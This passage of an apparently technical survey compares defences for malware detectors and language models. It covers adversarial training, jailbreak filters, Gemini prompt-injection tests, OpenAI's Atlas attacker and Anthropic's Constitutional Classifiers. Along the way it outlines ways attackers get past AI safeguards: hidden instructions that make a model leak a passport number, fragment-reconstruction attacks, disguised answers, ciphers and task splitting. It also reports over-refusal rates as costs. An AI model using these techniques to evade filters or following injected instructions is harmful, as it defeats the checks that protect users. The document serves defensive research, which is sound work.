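| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates with new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary monthly updates restored much of the accuracy but did little against attacks, and they gradually undid some of the effect of any earlier hardening. Only retraining on new attacks every month did well on both accuracy and resistance to attacks.

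The success rates in this comparison are probably far too low, however, because the attackers kept the policies they had learned against the original detectors. A single round of hardening cut the old agent's success rate to 0.1%, but in the earlier test a new agent trained against the hardened detectors succeeded on 9.9% of apps. The two tests cover different periods, but the gap suggests that most of the apparent protection came from testing against an outdated attacker. The monthly retraining schedule is promising, and a test with attackers that also retrain every month would show how well it works.

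### Refusal training without a list of edits

Refusal training has the same min-max structure, with harmful requests in place of malware and a refusal as the correct response. But nobody can list every way to edit a prompt, so $\Delta(x)$ has no definite boundary, and a language model is always exposed to something like capability drift. If the malware results carry over, refusal training should work well against attacks similar to those in the training data and less well against others.

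Results on models trained to resist attacks broadly fit this. Adaptive attacks nearly always defeated Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, two defenses of this kind. *Active Attacks* also found an asymmetry like the one between REPLICANT and APG. Training on the new attacker's prompts protected models against older methods much better than training on the older methods' prompts protected them against the new attacker.

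More training data does not help if it lacks variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more prompt injections made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a more detailed test, in which Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks hidden in material that the model reads for a user. In the test scenarios, the user asks for a summary of an email or a calendar event, and hidden text tries to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. Google generated many thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the hidden text and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on these pairs. The training data included attacks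 that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool.

Google then ran three automated attacks tuned against the new model. TAP (the *Tree of Attacks* method) and Actor Critic write in ordinary language, while Beam Search builds strings of random-looking text.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
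| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The TAP results are what we would expect from the malware experiments. TAP's success fell by almost half on the tool in the training data and hardly at all on the other one. The other two attacks don't fit this pattern. Actor Critic's success fell by 38% in relative terms on both tools, and Beam Search almost stopped working on both. Training on one tool therefore also protected the other, except against TAP, the strongest attack.

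A simpler explanation for the differences between attacks may be that some are easier to recognize, as with the fingerprints in the 2018 malware test. A model can learn to distrust random-looking text wherever it appears. TAP and Actor Critic write normal sentences, which contain far fewer signs of an attack. Google also suggests that Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. The comparison is between two generations of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

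Google ran a weaker test first, with 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one, even though they targeted five tools absent from the training data. Google acknowledges in its report that it would have greatly overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive attacks. McFadden and colleagues' outdated attackers probably led to a similar overestimate.

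The training did not obviously reduce general ability, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard, whereas the Android detectors lost about six points of F1 on average. A large language model may have more room to learn an extra skill. But a leaderboard score is a rough measure that could easily miss a small rise in the number of legitimate requests a model handles wrongly.

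Another approach disturbs the numbers inside the model during training, which requires no attack prompts. Google's report cites 2024 work by Xhonneux and colleagues in which robustness to such disturbances carried over to real text attacks. This is more encouraging than AutoRobust's results with gradient-based training, perhaps because almost any text is a valid prompt, while few altered reports match a working program.

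### Attackers inside the training loop

OpenAI generates new attacks to train the agent built into its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can read web pages, click and type for the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find ways of hijacking the agent, then trained the agent against such attacks. In one demonstration, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

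OpenAI uses adversarial training in repeated rounds. According to ITPro, it keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. That should work better than training on a fixed collection of attacks, for the same reason that repeated rounds worked on DCRat malware when one round had failed. Even so, OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", according to Fortune (2025).

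GPT-Red was trained by self-play, which extends this idea by training the attacker and the defending models together. Its success rate was under 4% against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks. The comparable figure for REPLICANT is 9.9%, against detectors hardened with REPLICANT. HCC's 51.2% shows that an attacker that works differently can do much better.

One clear advantage of self-play over the malware experiments is that the attacks in the training data can in principle become more varied during training, because a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of edits. This will happen only if the developer rewards variety, since automated attackers tend to repeat whatever works.

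### Updating a jailbreak detector week by week

Developers can't retrain a large language model every time someone publishes a new jailbreak, so its refusals are often months out of date. A separate input filter is easier to update. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such a filter needs retraining, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones dated from February to December 2023.

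A filter trained on one month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a filter retrained every week on its own labels, without checking them for errors, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining with correct labels, which would require people to label every prompt, did no better.

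This kind of retraining works as long as each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones. If the filter misses a new kind, it labels the prompt harmless and then trains on that mistake. A weak initial filter makes more of these mistakes. With only one week of human-labelled data to start, the filter couldn't reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% on both schedules when it was retrained with correct labels.

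Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained filter on two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were missing from the data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful answer, though it had been nearly perfect on ten months of human-written jailbreaks. This is the language model result most like the capability-drift test, and performance fell just as steeply.

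The near-perfect results are partly due to the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to their popularity on a website. The filter's task was easier than it sounds because the same templates recur week after week and none of the attackers was trying to get past the filter.

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which doesn't learn from examples, to catch new kinds of jailbreak. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the detector replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks how many different kinds of harm result. A general-purpose jailbreak should work with most of them. The detector caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It is less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to find new attacks,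 which analysts can then add to the filter's training data. It acts only after an attack has succeeded, whereas McFadden and colleagues' schedule is meant to find attacks before then.

### Whether language models learn the principle

A defender of refusal training could reply that malware classifiers are a poor guide to it. A classifier learns which features go with which label, but not what a file is for. A language model can interpret a rule such as "ignore instructions in documents that the user asked you to summarize" and might apply it to attacks unlike any in its training data. If so, the lack of a closed capability set would matter much less.

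Google's experiments provide some support. One defense was a warning to the model, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. In the calendar scenario, this cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%, even though that model had no special training against such attacks and TAP could adapt to the warning. On the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5, the same warning cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. A sentence of instructions thus reduced TAP's success far more than thousands of training examples did. Malware classifiers cannot follow instructions, so this defense cannot protect them.

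But the warning described the exact harm the test measured, and Google thinks it probably overfits to these simple scenarios. It could also stop the model from sharing private information when the user wants it to. The warning's position in the prompt also seems to have mattered a great deal. A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the untrusted text, had only a marginal effect. A model that had learned the principle should not depend so much on where the reminder appears. Spotlighting, which also relies on instructions, gave most models little protection against adaptive attacks.

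Some models from 2026 resist attacks much better. In Zhang and colleagues' test, pooled attacks succeeded in fewer than a fifth of the banking scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without any added defense, but in more than three quarters against the other four models. The two stronger models must have learned something that holds across many kinds of attack. They could have learned a principle, or their developers could have trained them on a much wider range of examples. Success rates alone don't show which. Greater capability alone doesn't explain the difference, since Google found that successive versions of Gemini became much more capable without a similar gain in robustness.

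Research on small models suggests the opposite. Chang and colleagues trained models on the same data and safety examples, but the models' failures differed more across pretraining runs than they should have if the models had learned a common principle. However, these models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may generalize better.

The capability-drift experiment suggests a more direct test. A developer could leave an entire class of attack, such as ciphers or fictional scenarios, out of a model's training, then let an adaptive attacker use that class against it. If the model had learned a principle, its robustness should fall much less than the Android detectors' did. Google's calendar test comes close, but it held out a tool rather than a method of attack. Google used the same three attack methods for the training data and the final test, and it describes the protection against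 unknown attacks as "unquantifiable".

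## Filter design, from malware classifiers to prompt and output filters

Retraining protects a detector mainly against edits that resemble its training data, and REPLICANT regained almost all of its success once it had new code fragments. Some researchers have therefore tried to build detectors on which a whole class of edits has little or no effect, however well the attacker chooses them. Such a detector might ignore the parts of a file that never run, count no feature as evidence that the file is benign, or classify pieces of the file separately and combine the results by vote. Each design loses some accuracy, and none protects against every edit.

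### Ignoring what never runs

A detector such as EMBER measures the whole file, including any padding that never runs. Quiring and colleagues call this mismatch between what the detector measures and what Windows uses the "semantic gap".

Some of the classifiers in PEberus, their entry in Microsoft's 2020 contest, cut the file off at the size it will have in memory, which removes much of what an attacker appends. All the EMBER-based ones leave out header fields such as the timestamp, which anyone can rewrite. PEberus then runs simple checks for three signs of padding: data in the gaps between sections, which normally hold only zeros; an unusually large share of the file after the last section; and two identical sections.

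These rules cover only the most common hiding places, as Quiring and colleagues acknowledge. They can also cause false alarms, because some legitimate installers keep most of their data after the last section. They are useful mainly because they push attackers toward changing code that runs, where a mistake can break the program.

### Scores that can only rise

A monotonic classifier never lowers its malware score when a program gains features. If *S* is the set of features in a program and *o* is any set that the attacker adds, then

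$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

Suppose a simple detector adds up points and blocks any app with 4 or more. Sending text messages is worth 3 points, reading the contact list is worth 2, and each of several popular libraries is worth −1. A malicious app that sends texts and reads contacts scores 5. If the attacker adds two of the libraries, the score falls to 3 and the app passes. A monotonic detector can't use negative points, so the libraries are worth 0 and the score stays at 5.

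This protection also blocks some legitimate apps. A legitimate messaging app also sends texts and reads contacts. The ordinary detector passes it because of its libraries, but the monotonic detector blocks it. In general, if a monotonic detector blocks a malicious app, it must also block any harmless app that has all the same features plus others.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured the drawback on 224,965 Android apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They trained detectors on the first year of data, updated them every month with 400 newly labeled apps, and tested them on the last 30 months. The table shows F1 scores without attacks.

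| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

An attacker with full access to the detector could add up to 100 code fragments to each app. It evaded the ordinary versions on 96.5% to 100% of the malware those versions had caught. It never evaded the monotonic versions, as the inequality guarantees.

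MalSets, the researchers' own design, keeps more of its accuracy because it restricts only its last step. A neural network turns each feature separately into 200 numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position *j*:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s)$$

An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. The last step adds these maxima with non-negative weights, so the final score can't fall either. The network $\phi$ can still have negative weights. DeepDrebin adds its features' contributions together, so all of its weights had to be non-negative, and it lost 24 points.

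MalSets also processes the name of every feature as text, while the other detectors use only a fixed list of 10,000 features. With that list, 32% of malware had the same features as harmless apps, compared with 3% when every feature was included.

Whether the protection is worth ten points of F1 depends on how much malware attackers disguise. Herzog and colleagues also tested an attacker who edited every malicious app, with the edited apps entering the monthly updates. MalSets stayed at an F1 of 38.4, while the version without the monotonic last step fell from 48.1 to 36.7. That version fell to 30.3 when the attacker also avoided the apps that analysts would pick for labeling. The monotonic version therefore scores higher when all malware is disguised, but an operator who expects only a small share to be disguised would probably do worse with it. The guarantee also covers only added content,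 so it does not apply to an attacker who removes or disguises features.

A monotonic classifier gives no guarantee if adding content to a file can lower its feature values. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives histograms as an example. If a suspicious byte value accounts for 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes, its share is 20%. Adding 1,000 other bytes cuts that share to 10%, though all 200 remain. EMBER's features include shares of this kind, and a monotonic neural network trained on them resisted eight automated attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

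Gimenez and colleagues then hand-picked 40 features that an attacker can't easily lower. With these features, the monotonic network resisted every attack but detected malware poorly, with only a 69.0% chance of scoring a random malicious file above a random harmless one. An ordinary network with the same features also resisted every attack, and its chance was 89.9%. The choice of features seems to have mattered more in practice than monotonicity, though only the monotonic network comes with a guarantee against untested attacks.

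They also prove a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of edits can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on suitably processed features. This is of limited practical use, because the proof builds the new features from the scores of a detector that is already robust. Their practical version, ERDALT, learns the processing from examples of attacks. If attackers can swap one Windows function for an equivalent, for instance, ERDALT can use the sum of the two functions' counts, which the swap doesn't change. It resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files with little loss of accuracy. But it accounts for only the swaps in its examples, so new edits threaten it much as they threaten a retrained detector.

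### A vote among pieces of a file

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, limit the influence of added content instead of ignoring it. Their detector cuts a file into chunks of equal size, classifies each chunk separately and goes with the majority. A tie counts as malicious. If each chunk has *z* bytes and the attacker inserts *p* bytes in one place, the insertion can affect at most

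$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{z} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. The verdict is certain to survive if

$$n_m \ge n_b + \Delta$$

where $n_m$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of chunks that the detector originally labels malicious and benign.

For example, a 51,200-byte file is cut into 100 chunks of 512 bytes, which produce 70 malicious votes and 30 benign ones. Inserting 10,000 bytes can affect at most 21 chunks. Even if all 21 produce benign votes, the benign total is only 51, and the file is still blocked. Overwriting 10,000 unused bytes is more dangerous, because each overwritten chunk can change a malicious vote to a benign one. Guaranteeing that the file is blocked then requires malicious votes to lead by $2\Delta = 42$, but they lead by only 40.

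The guarantee lowers accuracy only slightly. With 512-byte chunks, the detector MalConv classified 96.1% of ordinary test files correctly, down from 97.0%. Against an attack that combined several kinds of insertion, it caught 85.2% of malware, while MalConv without the vote caught 33.0%.

The guarantee covers fewer files as insertions get longer. The detector correctly classified and could guarantee 94.9% of files for insertions a tenth as long as the file, 85.6% for half as long and 43.1% for nine tenths. The share fell to zero for insertions as long as the file, because there can then be as many new chunks as old ones, enough to tie the vote even if every old chunk votes malicious. Some attack tools add far more than that. Even without an attack, a majority vote could miss a small malicious component inside a large legitimate program.

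### A certificate measured in the wrong units

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, take a vote among altered copies of a file's EMBER features. For each of 50 copies, their software sets some groups of features to zero and adds random noise to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. The certificate covers every feature vector within a distance of

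$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, *p* is a cautious estimate of how often the copies get the majority verdict, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into standard deviations. In their example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, so *p* is about 0.78. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the radius is about 0.23.

That limit applies to changes in feature vectors, but an attacker edits files. One short insertion can change the recorded file size by thousands, far beyond 0.23 unless somebody rescales the features. Even within the radius, it is doubtful that the guarantee holds as stated, because the formula comes from research on images in which every input value receives random noise, and here most features receive none in any given copy.

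The experiments don't settle whether smoothing helps against real attacks, because the real attack they tested was too weak. When a tool rewrote actual malware without changing what it did, the unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed detector caught 99.86%. The gap was large only when Giri and colleagues also corrupted the features directly. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the unprotected detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one caught 99.60%, but the corrupted features may not match any working program.

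### The winning entry in Microsoft's contest

PEberus combines several of these ideas, and independent attackers tested it in the 2020 contest. Few malware defenses have had such a test. To enter, a detector had to catch at least 90% of malware, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to disguise. They saw only the detectors' verdicts, and the organizers ran the submitted files to confirm that they still behaved like the originals.

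The core of PEberus is four classifiers based on EMBER, which differ in their features or training data. PEberus also includes a monotonic classifier, a set of signatures for known malware families, the three checks for stuffed files and the comparison with earlier submissions. The monotonic classifier uses absolute counts of short byte patterns, so padding can't dilute them. PEberus blocks a file if any component flags it, so an attacker has to get past all of them with the same file.

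This rule makes false alarms add up. If ten components raised them independently, each could have a false alarm rate of only about 0.1% if the combined rate is to stay near 1% ($1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.01$). In practice the components will often be wrong about the same files, so each can have a somewhat higher rate. A monotonic classifier is useful under this rule despite its poor accuracy, because the operator can set its threshold so high that it flags only the clearest cases and leave the rest to the other components.

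Five attackers took part. Of the disguised files that still worked, 23% evaded PEberus, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for a baseline built on EMBER. Adding content from harmless programs, chosen by an automated search, never succeeded against PEberus. Signing the files with homemade certificates succeeded for 18% of them.

One team, however, got all 50 files through, compared with an average of 23%, by encrypting each malicious program and hiding it inside another program that unpacked it when run. PEberus had blocked the edits that dilute evidence, but encryption hides the evidence from any static detector, so Quiring and colleagues suggest adding dynamic analysis.

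### The same designs applied to prompts

A prompt has no equivalent of the bytes that Windows never loads. A filter can strip invisible characters, but the language model processes everything else, and any of it may affect the answer. A semantic gap can still arise if the filter and the model receive different input, for example if the filter checks only text and the attacker puts the request in an image. Giving both the same input removes this gap.

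A monotonic prompt filter would refuse far too much, because added words often make a request harmless. "How do I kill a child" is alarming, but "How do I kill a child process in Linux" is a routine software question. A filter whose score can't fall as words are added must block the second if it blocks the first. Malware detectors have the same problem with messaging apps, but malicious features keep their meaning when the attacker adds others, while words added to a sentence can change what the earlier ones mean.

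A narrower rule might still be useful. Some additions take an attacker no effort and prove nothing, such as a claim to be a doctor or a statement that the request is for a novel. A designer could require that such claims never lower the score, while still allowing other context to lower it. Writers and doctors would then face more refusals, and somebody would have to decide which claims the rule covers.

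*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that provides certificates for prompts. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on what is left, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter would catch the original request, the method still blocks it after an attacker adds up to *d* tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

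The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter classifies plain requests, and it covers only additions. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or writes it in cipher, the prompt contains no original for the method to recover. The method also needs far more runs of the filter when the additions can be anywhere. For a prompt of 100 word pieces, checking for up to 20 added at the end takes 21 runs, while checking for up to three scattered anywhere takes 166,751. Like the monotonic filter, it can block harmless requests, because deleting the last three words of the Linux question leaves the alarming version.

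Voting by chunks suits prompts even less. A harmful request may be one sentence in a long document, so the chunk containing it would be outvoted. The request may also be split across several chunks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes "reconstruction attacks", in which the attacker scatters fragments of a request through harmless material and has the model put them together.

### Checking the answer

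These difficulties are a reason to check the answer as well, since an attacker who disguises a request still needs a usable reply. An output filter can even borrow the monotonic design. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output filter estimates after each word piece whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Late in training, the developers base the prediction at each point on the highest estimate so far:

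$$p_T = \max_{t \le T} \sigma(z_t)$$

where $\sigma(z_t)$ is the estimate after word piece *t*. This score can't fall as the answer gets longer, so a harmless ending can't cancel out a harmful middle. The reason for the design is practical, because once the system has stopped an answer it can't take the decision back. It is not a complete defense against padding, however, as reassuring text placed before the harmful part can still lower the later estimates.

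A filter can fail even when it has only one subject to block. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from helping users make a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training, and input and output filters all failed to prevent this completely. A classifier that read the whole conversation transcript did better but still failed in some cases. Several of the researchers also worked on Constitutional Classifiers, whose 2026 version likewise judges the answer and the conversation together.

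### Anthropic's filters and their false alarms

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. Anthropic reasoned that an amateur who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers, so a jailbreak that extracts only one is much less useful. A model without safety training wrote the filters' training examples, which were requests and answers for each permitted and forbidden category. The developers then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

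They tested a prototype with a public bounty, inviting 405 people and offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none answered more than five at full detail.

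This is strong evidence, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could not be deployed. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and it cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. However, this version was tested on prepared attacks, not by the bounty hunters. In 2025, therefore, Anthropic had not shown convincing human testing and a tolerable refusal rate in the same system.

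The first test also revealed an ordinary software bug. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

Further testing by Anthropic found that the 2025 design was vulnerable to the reconstruction attacks and to answers disguised so that they make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. For instance, an attacker might have the model call dangerous chemicals food flavorings. These tricks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly without them, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

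The exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt, was designed to address both. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this as 2.2 times fewer per query. An improvement is plausible, but with so few cases, two equally strong designs would show a gap at least this large in the new filter's favor about a quarter of the time by chance.

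The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old filters, so the developers put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. In this cascade, the first classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the second, which makes the decision. In the final system, the first classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model has already computed while writing its answer. This reduced the compute to less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's.

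| System | Human testing | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 hours | About 44% | – |
| 2025 chemical weapons version | None | 0.38 points more | 23.7% on top of the model |
| 2026 final system | Over 1,700 hours | 0.05% | Under 1/40 of the exchange classifier |

Nobody who tested the final system found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is a better result than the 2025 one because humans tested the same system that had the low refusal rate. The system is still not secure against experts. Specialists outside the bounty program broke an earlier version of the cascade with universal jailbreaks, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also got nearly all of its test prompts past Anthropic's classifiers.

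Out of a million exchanges, the prototype would have refused about 440,000, the chemical weapons version about 3,800 more than the model alone, and the final system 500. But if ten of those exchanges were real attacks and the final system caught them all, only 10 of its 500 refusals, or 2%, would be correct.

### Two ways to combine filters

PEberus blocks a file if any component flags it, while a cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. This keeps false alarms down, since the second stage can clear an exchange that the first flagged. But if an attacker fools the first stage, the second, which uses more compute, never checks the exchange. Anthropic guards against this by making the first stage flag exchanges very readily.

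In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first used a lightweight classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then dropped the classifier and protected every request.

Their final design needs no training. It marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the model reread its answer in a fresh context before releasing it. They tested it on two small open models, once with fixed prompts and once with an attacking model that had ten attempts per request. They measured false refusals on 250 safe questions worded to look harmful, so those rates are much higher than ordinary users would see.

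| Model | Defense | Success, fixed prompts | Success, ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
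| Llama-3.1-8B | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The results on the fixed prompts did not predict that the reminder would hold up about twice as well as Spotlighting on Llama. Most of the rise in attack success under ten attempts came from trying again. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker who never saw the replies beat the layered defense on 41, compared with 48 for one who did. This resembles the malware experiments in which random edits achieved much of what a trained agent did.

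The answer check brought most of the benefit and caused a minority of the false refusals. On Qwen's fixed prompts, the two input measures together left a success rate of 18.3%, hardly better than Spotlighting alone, and adding the answer check cut it to 9.7%. The check caused 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. An answer check without the input measures might therefore be a better tradeoff, though Bayoumi and colleagues did not test one. Two input measures tend to fail together, because both depend on the model following an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The answer check instead fails when the model can't recognize its own harmful output, and Qwen was apparently much worse at recognizing it than Llama.

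These rates are all far higher than those for Anthropic's filters, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Bayoumi and colleagues used small models with no special training and covered a broad range of harms, while Anthropic trained its filters for a few subjects and counted only detailed answers.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and makes either verdict wrong, by spreading if the verdict is "harmless" and doing nothing if the verdict is "virus".

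*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to filters on language models. A model's answer may be a program, so deciding whether it is harmful can be impossible too. The paper adds two arguments that matter more in practice. A model that can follow instructions can encode its answer so that the filter can't read it, and a user can split a forbidden task into questions that are each acceptable, then combine the answers.

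Cohen proved that no detector can avoid every error, but a defender can choose which errors to make. A company that allows only approved programs to run will stop every unapproved virus but also block a lot of harmless software. A language model filter can likewise refuse anything it can't decode. Anthropic trained its 2025 input filter to block attempts to set up a code, and the exchange classifier usually sees the key, because the user has to explain the code to the model somewhere in the conversation. An attacker could still use a code that the large model can follow but the smaller filter can't. A probe may help because it works from the large model's own computations.

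Splitting a task leaves a filter nothing to block in any single exchange, so that problem falls to monitoring across requests.

Even an imperfect filter can make a long project impractical. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry a failed step. Neither assumption is likely to hold for an automated agent, which can keep trying and reuse whatever worked on the previous step.
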